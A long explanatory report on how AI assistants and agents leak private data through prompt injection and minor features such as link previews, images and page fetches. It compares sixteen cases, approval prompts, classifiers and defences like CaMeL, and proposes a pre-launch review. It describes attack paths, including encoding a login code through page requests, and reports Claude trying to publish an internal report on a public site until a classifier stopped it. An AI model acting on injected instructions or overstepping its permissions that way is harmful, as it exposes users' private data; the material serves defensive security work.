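Connectors can label their tools, so a product might skip the prompt for a tool marked "read-only" and show a warning for one marked "destructive". MCP's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, although products vary in how strictly they follow this. A dishonest connector can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the MCP specification has a rule against trusting labels from unknown sources.

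Even an accurate "read-only" label can mislead, because it means only that a tool doesn't change anything. Such a tool can still send data out by opening a web page, as happened with Rovo. MCP has a separate label for tools that contact the outside world, which a product would need to check as well. Users seem to find read-only access reassuring. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, 98.1% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

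The table shows whether a prompt would have appeared at the moment the data left.

| Case | How the data left | Would the user have seen a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The agent opened a pull request | Yes, unless they had chosen "Always Allow" |
| Rovo | The assistant opened a web address | No |
| Diagram | The product drew a picture | No, because this was not a tool call |
| Schema | The editor downloaded a file | No; at most, one for saving the data file earlier |

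### What the prompts leave out

An approval prompt usually describes one tool call, but the danger often comes from several in a row. In the GitHub attack, a user approving each call would first have seen the request to read issues that they had asked for, then requests to read private repositories, which might have seemed odd but not alarming. Only the pull request showed private information going somewhere public, and the user would have had to read its full text to notice.

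The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, but inputs can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

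### Whether people read them

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

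The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the results to justify showing fewer prompts. Both are reasons not to apply the 13.6% to everyday work. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes did not change.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is weaker evidence of how closely users pay attention, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. They may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, but the higher rejection rate does suggest that people engage more with a question about the whole task than with a series of questions about individual commands.

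People appear more careful in surveys. Of the 107 practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Being careful about code doesn't seem to make people careful about approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also see the most prompts.

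All this evidence comes from people who work with software. Office workers who connect an assistant to their email might read prompts more carefully because they see fewer of them, or they might understand them less well.

### Replacing most prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and Team users. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In an experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through.

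The classifier also checks whether a pull request would go to a public, private or trusted repository, which is what mattered in the GitHub attack. Checking the destination can help even when there is no attacker. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is more mixed. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models themselves accounted for most of the protection. Apollo Research, a safety company, aimed its attacks at the classifier itself, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

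An automatic check can also leave a few decisions to the user, who is more likely to read a prompt that rarely appears. For the Atlassian connector, Willison advises prompting the user only before a reply that an attacker might see. The MCP blog describes a stricter version, in which the product blocks tools that contact the outside world once a session has accessed private data. Products would need reliable labels for tools that access private data and tools that contact the outside world. Five proposals for new labels or related features were open in March 2026.

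In November, the Model Context Protocol project published a draft extension for sending files between assistants and connected services, and it expects to finish the extension before the end of the year. A file can reach its destination without passing through the model, so a check of only the model's output would miss the file's contents. The draft requires the user's approval before a file is sent, but if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent.

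## What the cases share and why threat modelling misses them

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the time from the first private report to the fix or, where people were already using the feature in public, from the start of the trouble to the company's first main restriction.

| Case | Entry point | Data within reach | Exit channel | What the victim had to do | Who used it | Time to fix |
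|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's repeat command | Public message | None | Public post | Nothing | Real users | Offline in a day |
| Grok's image edits | Reply or edit button | Photos on X | Public post | Post a photo | Real users | About two weeks, with gaps |
| ChatGPT's shared chats | None | The shared chat | Public page, then search engines | Share and tick a box | Real users | Days, but copies remained |
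| "Summarize" buttons | Prefilled link | None taken | None (changes memory) | Click | Real companies | No single fix |
| EchoLeak | Email | Mail, files and chats | Image, through Teams | Ask a work question | Researchers | About four months |
| ReLeak | Email | Mail, files and chats | Image, saved document or code | Ask a work question | Researchers | 4 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's Slack connector | Source file | A developer's files | Link preview | Have the agent read the file | Researchers | Never; Anthropic archived it |
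| Reprompt | Prefilled link | Personal details and past chats | Page fetch | Click | Researchers | About five months |
| SearchLeak | Prefilled link | Mail, meetings and files | Image, through Bing | Click | Researchers | Fixed by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Prefilled link | Connected mail and files | Page fetch | Click | Researchers | About eight months |
| SpAIware | Web page | All later chats | Image | Have ChatGPT read a page | Researchers | About four months, exit only |
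| ZombieAgent | Shared file, then email | Mail and later chats | Ready-made links | Share a file | Researchers | About three months |
| Claude's sandbox | Document | Past chats and files | Upload to the attacker's account | Ask for a summary | Researchers | Still open after two months |
| ChatGPT's package server | Pasted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Connected Gmail | Notes on a shared server | Send a message | Researchers | Closed before the report was finished |
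| GitHub connector | Public bug report | Private repositories | Public pull request | Ask about open issues | Researchers | No complete fix |
| Rovo | Uploaded guide | Tickets and documents | Page fetch | Ask for help with tickets | Researchers | Unconfirmed after 11 weeks |

Twelve of the sixteen cases are researchers' demonstrations, and all twelve involved stealing data. In nine of them, the data left when software requested a web address to show a picture, preview a link or open a page. (In ReLeak, code also sent the data directly.) In the other three, the data ended up on a service the product already trusted, such as GitHub or Anthropic's own file store.

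In the four real-world cases, nobody broke into an account. People openly asked Tay and Grok for what they wanted, the owners of the indexed chats had pressed the share button themselves, and the companies behind the "Summarize" buttons wanted publicity. People were harmed mostly because a feature made something public, while the thefts through hidden instructions have no confirmed victims.

Companies also acted faster when the trouble was public. Microsoft took Tay offline in a day and OpenAI withdrew its search option within days, while fixes for privately reported problems with known dates took four weeks to eight months. A scandal puts more pressure on a company, but the public cases were also easier to fix, since switching a feature off takes less work than making it safe.

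### Are minor features the dominant weakness?

The table can't settle this, because it includes only cases that involve a minor feature. Vulnerability databases give a more neutral sample, and attacks of this kind are a small minority in them. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers then checked by hand whether an attacker would need the model. They found 116 flaws with a real connection to language models, and only 41 that depended on something the model wrote or decided. Most of the rest were ordinary programming mistakes.

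Of the 41 flaws, 20 involved running code that the model had written, 7 involved running database queries, 7 involved tool calls and 4 involved displaying the model's output. The last two groups are closest to the cases in the table, and together they make up 27% of the 41 but only 0.4% of all the flaws collected. The boundary is blurry, however, because the model-written code group includes a flaw in a convenience feature, the calculator in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications.

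*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) labels 100 GitHub security advisories by type of risk, allowing several labels per advisory. Supply chain problems, which come from third-party models, data or software, were the most common at 44%. Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than it should, accounted for 20% and prompt injection for 18%.

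Both studies cover open-source software, but most of the cases in the table concern hosted products such as Copilot and ChatGPT. Companies repair these products on their own servers, sometimes with little public record, so the databases probably undercount attacks like EchoLeak by an unknown amount.

Lists of AI incidents are no better for counting, because they mix demonstrations with actual harm. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, includes *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), although SearchLeak has no known victims.

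Security companies also influence which flaws become public. Cato, Varonis, PromptArmor, Radware and Check Point all sell protection, and showing that data can be stolen from a famous assistant through an innocent-looking feature is good advertising. PromptArmor advertises the high success rates in *FrontierBreach*, its test of how easily attacks succeed against leading models, which draws on attacks its own researchers discovered. The flaws are real, but the published cases probably lean towards attacks that an outsider can easily find and demonstrate.

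"Dominant" is therefore too strong for AI products in general. The narrower claim that attackers usually get data out through a minor feature holds up better for published thefts from hosted assistants. This is partly true by definition, because a model can only write text and some feature has to transmit it. More surprisingly, that feature was often a picture, a preview or a page fetch, and rarely a tool for sending messages, which any designer would expect to be risky.

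### Is the model the real cause?

A rival view is that the cause is the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and that the features are only exits for stolen information. That one weakness explains EchoLeak, SpAIware, the GitHub theft and several others, whereas blaming the features requires a separate explanation for each. It also fits what happened at Microsoft, where researchers kept finding new exits after earlier repairs. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* argues that the SearchLeak patch closed one path and left the underlying architecture alone. A model that never followed instructions in hidden text would protect every exit from such attacks at once, including exits that nobody has thought of yet.

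Models have also become much harder to fool. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 33.6% of the time within ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A newer set of Gray Swan's attacks worked on Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen, according to the system card (a report on a model's safety tests) that Anthropic published in September 2026. Within fifteen attempts, the attacks worked 9.2% of the time on the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% of the time on most of the others. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

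In Anthropic's September tests, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in seven of 110 browser environments when its extra safeguards were off, and in none when they were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, however, reported that no attack had succeeded against the model in 129 browser tests.

### Why a low success rate still matters

Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 100,000 people whose assistants read it, and each assistant has a 0.1% chance of obeying. The expected number of thefts is

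100,000 × 0.001 = 100

An attacker can also try one person repeatedly. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, this gives 1.5% for 15 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the second formula overstates the danger. For Fable 5.1, Gray Swan measured an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, below the predicted 1.5%. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. On some tasks, almost every attack seems to fail, so an attacker who has failed ten times will probably fail again.

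The expected number of thefts is 100 whether or not the attempts succeed independently of each other. If the email worked on either everybody or nobody, the attacker would have one chance in a thousand of robbing all 100,000 people, and the average would still be 100.

The 0.1% figure may overstate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because Gray Swan chose its 1,804 attacks for working well across different models, and an emailed attack has no effect until an assistant reads it. But the figure is far too low for an attacker who can practise. Anthropic reports that a Gray Swan program trained on the same 40 coding tasks it attacked succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87%. Filters that look for injected instructions cut the second figure to 12.80%. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely know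 the exact task and would risk detection if they tried 200 times.

All the stronger program's successes came through a safety feature in Anthropic's product, which sends some requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that the newer model, Fable 5.1, answered itself led to a success. The two groups of requests may have differed in difficulty, but the result gives some support to each view, since the newer model resisted the attacks and the product still failed because of how Anthropic had built it.

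### Cases that a better model would not have prevented

Seven of the sixteen cases did not depend on the model treating data as instructions. No model played a part in publishing the shared chats. Tay and Grok did what users openly asked. Grok should have refused many of those requests, but that is a different failure. In Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and the "Summarize" buttons, the attacker's text arrived as the user's own prompt. ChatGPT's package server could count as an eighth case, because the victim might have pasted in the malicious prompt.

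Blaming convenience features leaves some of the harm unexplained. Blocking every route by which data could leave would not have stopped Tay from making up offensive posts, or ChatGPT from giving harmful advice after Radware altered the medical history in its memory.

Most of the thefts needed both an injected instruction and a way to send data out, so blocking either would have stopped them. A sandbox that blocks outside connections will stop an upload however the attacker words the request, provided the block works, which Copilot's did not. A model's success rate at resisting injections is less dependable because it applies only to the kinds of attack that somebody has tried.

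### Threat modelling a link preview

Companies commonly look for such weaknesses through threat modelling. A team first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use the product, the programs that process data, the places that store it and the routes it takes between them. Lines called trust boundaries mark where data passes between parts that should not fully trust each other, such as a company's server and a stranger's website.

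The team then works through the diagram with a checklist. A well-known one is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 and named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Here is how it might apply to link previews in a chat app that has no AI agents:

| Threat | Question about the preview | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Could a page imitate a bank's card? | Show the site's real address |
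| Tampering | Could the page change after the app makes the card? | Accept the risk |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Could a user deny posting the link? | Keep a log |
| Information disclosure | Could the request reveal the reader's location? | Fetch from the company's server |
| Denial of service | Could a huge file overload the server? | Limit the size |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra permissions) | Could a hostile page take over the program that reads it? | Isolate the program |

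These answers are sensible, and the preview would probably pass. The team has assumed the web address itself is harmless, because a person chose it and it rarely contains a secret.

After the company lets AI agents post messages, the diagram of the link preview still shows an address going in and a request going out. But the address may now come from a model that has just read a customer's file and a stranger's web page, so the request can carry the customer's details to the stranger.

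STRIDE covers this kind of leak under information disclosure. A team that went back to the diagram and asked who writes the address, and what it might contain, would have a good chance of finding the leak. But the team responsible for the preview has changed nothing, so it has no obvious reason to look again. The agent's developers have something new to review, but they may draw the whole chat app as one box labelled "Slack", which hides the preview.

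The model is also hard to represent in such a diagram because any text it takes in may affect anything it puts out, whereas in ordinary software the code determines which inputs can affect which outputs. A reviewer who checks each connection separately will find that the company has approved the agent to read web pages, read customer files and post messages. Together, these permissions are all an attacker needs for the theft.

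Companies rarely publish their threat models, so outsiders can't tell which companies made these mistakes. The evidence for what went wrong comes from how the flaws worked and how companies handled reports of them.

### One new feature, twelve new paths

Suppose an assistant has four entry points (email, web pages, uploaded files and prefilled links), three sources of private data (the mailbox, stored files and past chats) and two exits (images and page fetches). An attacker could in principle combine any entry point with any source and any exit, which gives

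4 × 3 × 2 = 24 paths

If the company adds link previews, there are three exits and 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 paths, so the one small feature the team reviewed adds twelve ways to lose data.

The count is only a rough guide. Some paths won't work because the product may block certain combinations, as OpenAI tried to do with connectors and memory. The count also leaves out paths that memory creates, since an attacker's text can enter in one conversation and data can leave in another.

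In SearchLeak, Varonis needed three features for the theft, and each can look acceptable alone. Links that carry a search query are useful, most chat products display answers while the model is still writing, and Bing is a reasonable place for a Microsoft product to get pictures.

### Old assumptions and divided responsibility

Many of these features were safe enough until AI changed the assumptions behind them. Designers of link previews assumed that the sender trusted the link, and makers of code editors assumed that only the programmer would change the settings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of SQL injection, a decades-old weakness that takes a new form when a model writes the database query or when untrusted text from the database goes into a prompt.

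Shifat and colleagues likewise found no new kind of coding mistake in the 295 advisories they collected. The most common mistakes were familiar, such as running untrusted text as code. The advisories had no standard field for whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to work that out themselves. Someone who relied on the official categories would see familiar problems and might apply the usual fixes.

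Those fixes may not work well. Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to repair the flaws in their collection, and the agents succeeded less often when the flaw involved a model. In their analysis of the failures, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. Human engineers presumably also find it hard to close the hole without breaking the feature.

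The older feature and the new assistant also often belong to different companies or teams. Slack runs the previews, but Anthropic wrote the connector that leaked data through them. Within Microsoft, Copilot's image rules allowed Bing and Teams, which presumably have their own engineers. Someone improving Bing's image search would have had little reason to think about Copilot. OpenAI's Mac app lacked a check that the web version already had, although no public account describes how OpenAI's teams divided the work.

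### Model tests and ageing allowlists

Developers now publish detailed results on how often their models obey injected instructions, but those results don't test a company's own product, because the same model can perform very differently in different settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

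Anthropic also tests some of its products, including the browser functions in Claude Cowork. These tests measure whether an attack succeeds in the situations the testers set up. They are not designed to reveal that a sandbox accepts another customer's API key, or that Bing will forward a request to any address. To find such flaws, a tester would have to assume the model has already obeyed the attacker and examine what the software lets it do.

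An allowlist can also become less safe even if nobody edits it, because the owner of a permitted site can add a function that forwards data. Bing may be an example, since it was on Copilot's list in 2025 and researchers used it as a relay in 2026.

Known weaknesses can also go unfixed. Tenable told OpenAI about a way around ChatGPT's link check in December 2024, and OpenAI still had not fixed it when the advisory came out. Rehberger had meanwhile presented a similar bypass at a security conference, so attackers could also have learned of the weakness.

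### Reports that companies closed

Researchers warned companies about several of these problems, but the companies sometimes misclassified the reports. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report about ChatGPT's memory as a "Model Safety Issue" and, according to Futurism, issued a patch only after he showed that false memories could lead to data theft.

Tenable had to make a similar case in December 2024, after its researchers found that text in a website's comments could plant memories in ChatGPT when a user asked for a summary of the page. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable first received an automatic reply, then a request for the details of its support ticket, and had to explain that it was reporting a security issue. Anthropic likewise closed Rehberger's report on Claude's sandbox as out of scope, then reversed the decision five days later.

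Microsoft's treatment of four Copilot reports is more debatable. In January 2026, the engineer John Russell published findings that included ways to reveal Copilot's hidden instructions, get around its file upload limits and run commands in its sandbox. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft had closed the reports because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne describes the dispute as one over whether these were real threats or known limitations of language models.

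The decision was at least consistent with Microsoft's published rules, under which prompt injections normally earn no reward if they have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This is reasonable, because a person who runs commands in their own sandbox has not harmed anyone, and a company can't pay for every odd thing a chatbot does.

But the rule suits complete attacks better than parts of one. A researcher who finds only an entry point or only an exit may be unable to show any effect on another user. If the company closes the report and changes nothing, the weakness remains until somebody finds the missing part. In the summer of 2026, two other teams escaped from Copilot's sandbox. There is no public evidence that they used Russell's findings, but their work suggests that the sandbox deserved attention.

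Even when a company accepts a report, the official record may give little indication of the danger. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists severity scores of only 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web instead reports that both gave it 6.5.

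The scores probably differ because of a disagreement over whether one click counts as user interaction. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, gives the higher score of 7.5 and lists user interaction as "none". Changing that field to "required" lowers the standard formula's result to 6.5. The victim had to click a link, so 6.5 is the better score under the rules, although the link was to a genuine Microsoft address.

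The same entry describes SearchLeak as "Missing authentication for critical function". It doesn't mention a prefilled link, an image or Bing, so an engineer at another company searching the records for image leaks would probably not find it.

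## Reviewing features before launch

Public records of past flaws rarely tell engineers which features to worry about, so a company has to look for the weak points in its own product. The best time is before launch, when no customers depend on the feature yet. A product team could review a new feature in seven steps:

1. List every feature that reads, stores, displays or sends anything, including features that other teams own.
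2. Mark each one as an entry point, a source of private data, an exit channel or a combination of these.
3. Trace the new paths that the feature would create from an entry point, through private data, to an exit, and check them against rules agreed in advance.
4. Ask who could misuse the feature openly, and who could harm themselves with it by accident.
5. Test the assembled product, with the model, the old features and the new one running together.
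6. Name one person who owns the outcome.
7. Write down which later changes would reopen the review.

Much of this is ordinary threat modelling. The main additions are the list of older features and the conditions for reopening. They are needed because several features in the cases above became dangerous only when a company connected a model to them.

A new colour scheme or keyboard shortcut gets no mark at step 2, so the review can stop there. Only features that take in outside text, hold private data or send something need the remaining steps. This should limit the delays that product teams will worry about.

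### An email assistant with link previews

Suppose a small company sells an assistant that works alongside a user's email inbox. It summarises new mail, reads attachments, answers questions about old messages and remembers the user's preferences. It also drafts replies, but only the user can send them. It doesn't show images from outside sites.

The company now wants to add link previews. Whenever a link appears in an answer or a draft, the company's server would fetch the page and display a card with its title and picture. The team's list might look like this:

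| Feature | Entry point | Private data | Exit channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attachments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saved preferences | No, if only the user can add them | Yes | No |
| Drafted replies | No | No | Yes, when the user presses Send |
| Links in answers | No | No | Yes, when the user clicks |
| Link previews (new) | Yes, if the model reads the card | No | Yes, automatically |

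The assistant now has two entry points, three sources of private data and two exits, which makes 12 possible paths for stolen data. Each requires the user to send or click something. The previews would add a third exit, creating six more paths that work without the user sending or clicking anything. If the model could also read the cards, hostile web pages would become a third entry point and the total would rise from 18 to 27. The team can avoid that increase by keeping the cards' text away from the model, which doesn't need it.

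An assistant with ten entry points, ten data sources and ten exits would have 1,000 paths, too many to examine one by one. But all the paths through a preview end in the same request. If the model can't influence which address the server requests, none of those paths works, regardless of which email started the attack or which data it targeted. The team can therefore examine each exit once, asking what determines the destination and content of each request.

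For some of the ways data can leave, reviewers also have to check whose account receives it, as the uploads from Claude's sandbox showed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple pass mark for the new paths. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

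- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C is broader than his third condition because it also covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files.

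The email assistant currently passes because it has A and B, but the user controls C by sending every reply. The previews would give it C without anyone's approval, so the feature fails as proposed.

Meta considers a similar email assistant and gives three ways it could pass. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without access to sensitive data, which removes B but leaves little for an email assistant to do. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests restricting C by opening only addresses that come from trusted sources, not addresses the agent wrote itself. This restriction also suits link previews well.

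An agent can also change its combination during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This wouldn't help the email assistant, because a mailbox contains both strangers' text and private data.

Human approval is the weakest part of the rule. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Meta also notes that asking for approval can be disruptive or ineffective for tasks that run in the background.

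The Rule of Two applies within a single session, which causes trouble when an assistant has memory. A note saved from a hostile email can affect a later session that appears to contain no untrusted text. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by labeling stored data so that restrictions on its use still apply in later requests. A team using the Rule of Two should likewise count a memory as untrusted if it came from an untrusted source.

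The rule also wouldn't have flagged Grok's image edits. Grok read strangers' requests and posted pictures publicly, which are properties A and C, but it didn't need private data. Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection and doesn't claim it covers other harms, so the review has a separate step for open misuse.

### Checking links before the server opens them

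The company could restrict C with OpenAI's crawler check, which lets an address load automatically only if that exact address is already public. OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites partly because a strict list produces frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. According to OpenAI's account of its prompt injection defences, it uses the same check when its Atlas browser opens pages or bookmarks and when its Deep Research tool searches or visits pages.

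But many of the most useful links in email are unique to the recipient. A crawler would never have found a parcel's tracking page or the invitation to a private meeting. When ChatGPT can't verify a link, it may warn the user that the address could include information from the conversation. Sometimes the user wants to share that information. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that reveals to the site that the user lives in London. If a website has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site.

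The email assistant could avoid these interruptions by showing an unverified link without a card. Users would lose the picture and headline, but the link would still work. The company would need access to a large web index, though, which it couldn't build cheaply itself.

Some data could still leak through public addresses. An attacker could publish ten pages, one for each digit, and wait for the crawler to find them. Hidden instructions could then make the assistant include the pages that spell out a six-digit login code. Each address would pass the check, but the order of the requests would reveal the code. ZombieAgent used ready-made addresses in much the same way. The company could make this harder by limiting the number of cards in an answer, but a short secret can leak in a few requests.

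### Tracking where data came from

Another way to restrict an exit is to track the source of the data that reaches it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys such designs and relates them to information-flow control, a field of computer security dating from the 1970s. One of the best-known designs is CaMeL, published in 2025.

Suppose the user writes, "Find the hotel's address in Anna's email and send it to Ben." With CaMeL, the request would go through roughly these steps:

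1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program finds Anna's email, extracts the hotel's address and sends it to Ben.
2. A separate model reads the email and returns the address. This model can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the policy allows data from that source to go to that destination.

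Hidden text in Anna's email could make the reading model return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step or change the recipient. The policy could also forbid the program from putting mailbox data into a web address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL also checks where the message's contents came from.

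Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the downsides of this protection in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran CaMeL on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attacks three times. Some CaMeL attack runs didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
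|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks, but with them on, CaMeL completed only a little over half as many tasks. The test used just 16 tasks, so these results are imprecise. Still, Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks but only eight after its developers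 turned on its policies.

Randori loses less because its plan can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. This also explains its two failures, in which the user had asked it to make a payment according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Tracking the data's source can't resolve these cases, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by leaving something unchanged. Suppose it changes a value only if the user's bank balance is low. Anyone who sees the value unchanged can infer that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL marks the value as secret only when it changes. Their own system has computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of mistake, though a plan that trusts the wrong file can still let an attack through.

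CaMeL did much worse on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task required the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before paying. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the four main models, but it also completed none of the tasks.

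Other defences failed in different ways. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 38% of attacks succeeded. Marking outside text as untrusted gave a completion rate of 55% but let 28% of attacks through. A filter called ProtectAI stopped nearly all the attacks and all the useful work, because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. DRIFT, which can revise its plan, completed 30% of tasks and let through fewer than 1% of attacks.

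These tasks were deliberately hard for a fixed plan, whereas only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning by Li and colleagues' count. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, but a real product could ask when its plan had to change. Their attacks were fairly weak and the four main models were older, so the results are better evidence of lost usefulness than of security against a determined attacker.

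The email company could borrow CaMeL's idea for preview cards alone by recording whether the user or the model put each link into a draft. The server would then fetch cards only for the user's links. This would be much easier than rebuilding the whole assistant around CaMeL, because the company wouldn't have to track every piece of data or make the assistant plan its work in advance.

### Open misuse and accidents

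Even if every link came from a person, someone could misuse the previews. A user might paste the address of a page on the company's internal network. The company's server may be able to open that page even though the user can't, and the preview card would then show part of it. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, found the same kind of flaw in an AI product that processes video. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outdated video component let a malicious file make the server contact internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A preview server needs internet access to work, so the email company would instead block it from reaching internal addresses, including through redirects.

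The review should also cover accidents. Someone might paste a link to a private document that opens without a password, and the server could store part of the document. Some sign-in links work only once, so a preview might use one up before the recipient clicked it. The company could delete cached pages quickly and let users remove a card, but it can't reliably recognise every private or single-use link. An "Add preview" button would be safer than fetching the page as soon as the user pastes the link, though it adds a click.

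Microsoft's red team also considers ordinary users who cause harm unintentionally. Anyone reviewing a share button would benefit from doing the same, since the person most likely to be harmed is the user who presses it.

### Testing the assembled product

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm and working backwards. For the email assistant, the harm might be a stranger getting a customer's login code. The testers would list every request that leaves the company's systems, then find out which ones the model's output could influence.

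Testing only the model can miss such problems. In one Microsoft operation, testers prompted a product in a less common language to discover its internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.

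That assumption makes the most important preview test quite simple, because the testers don't need to fool the model. They replace its answer with one they wrote, which includes a link to their own test server with a made-up secret in the address. If the server logs a request before anyone clicks the link, the feature fails.

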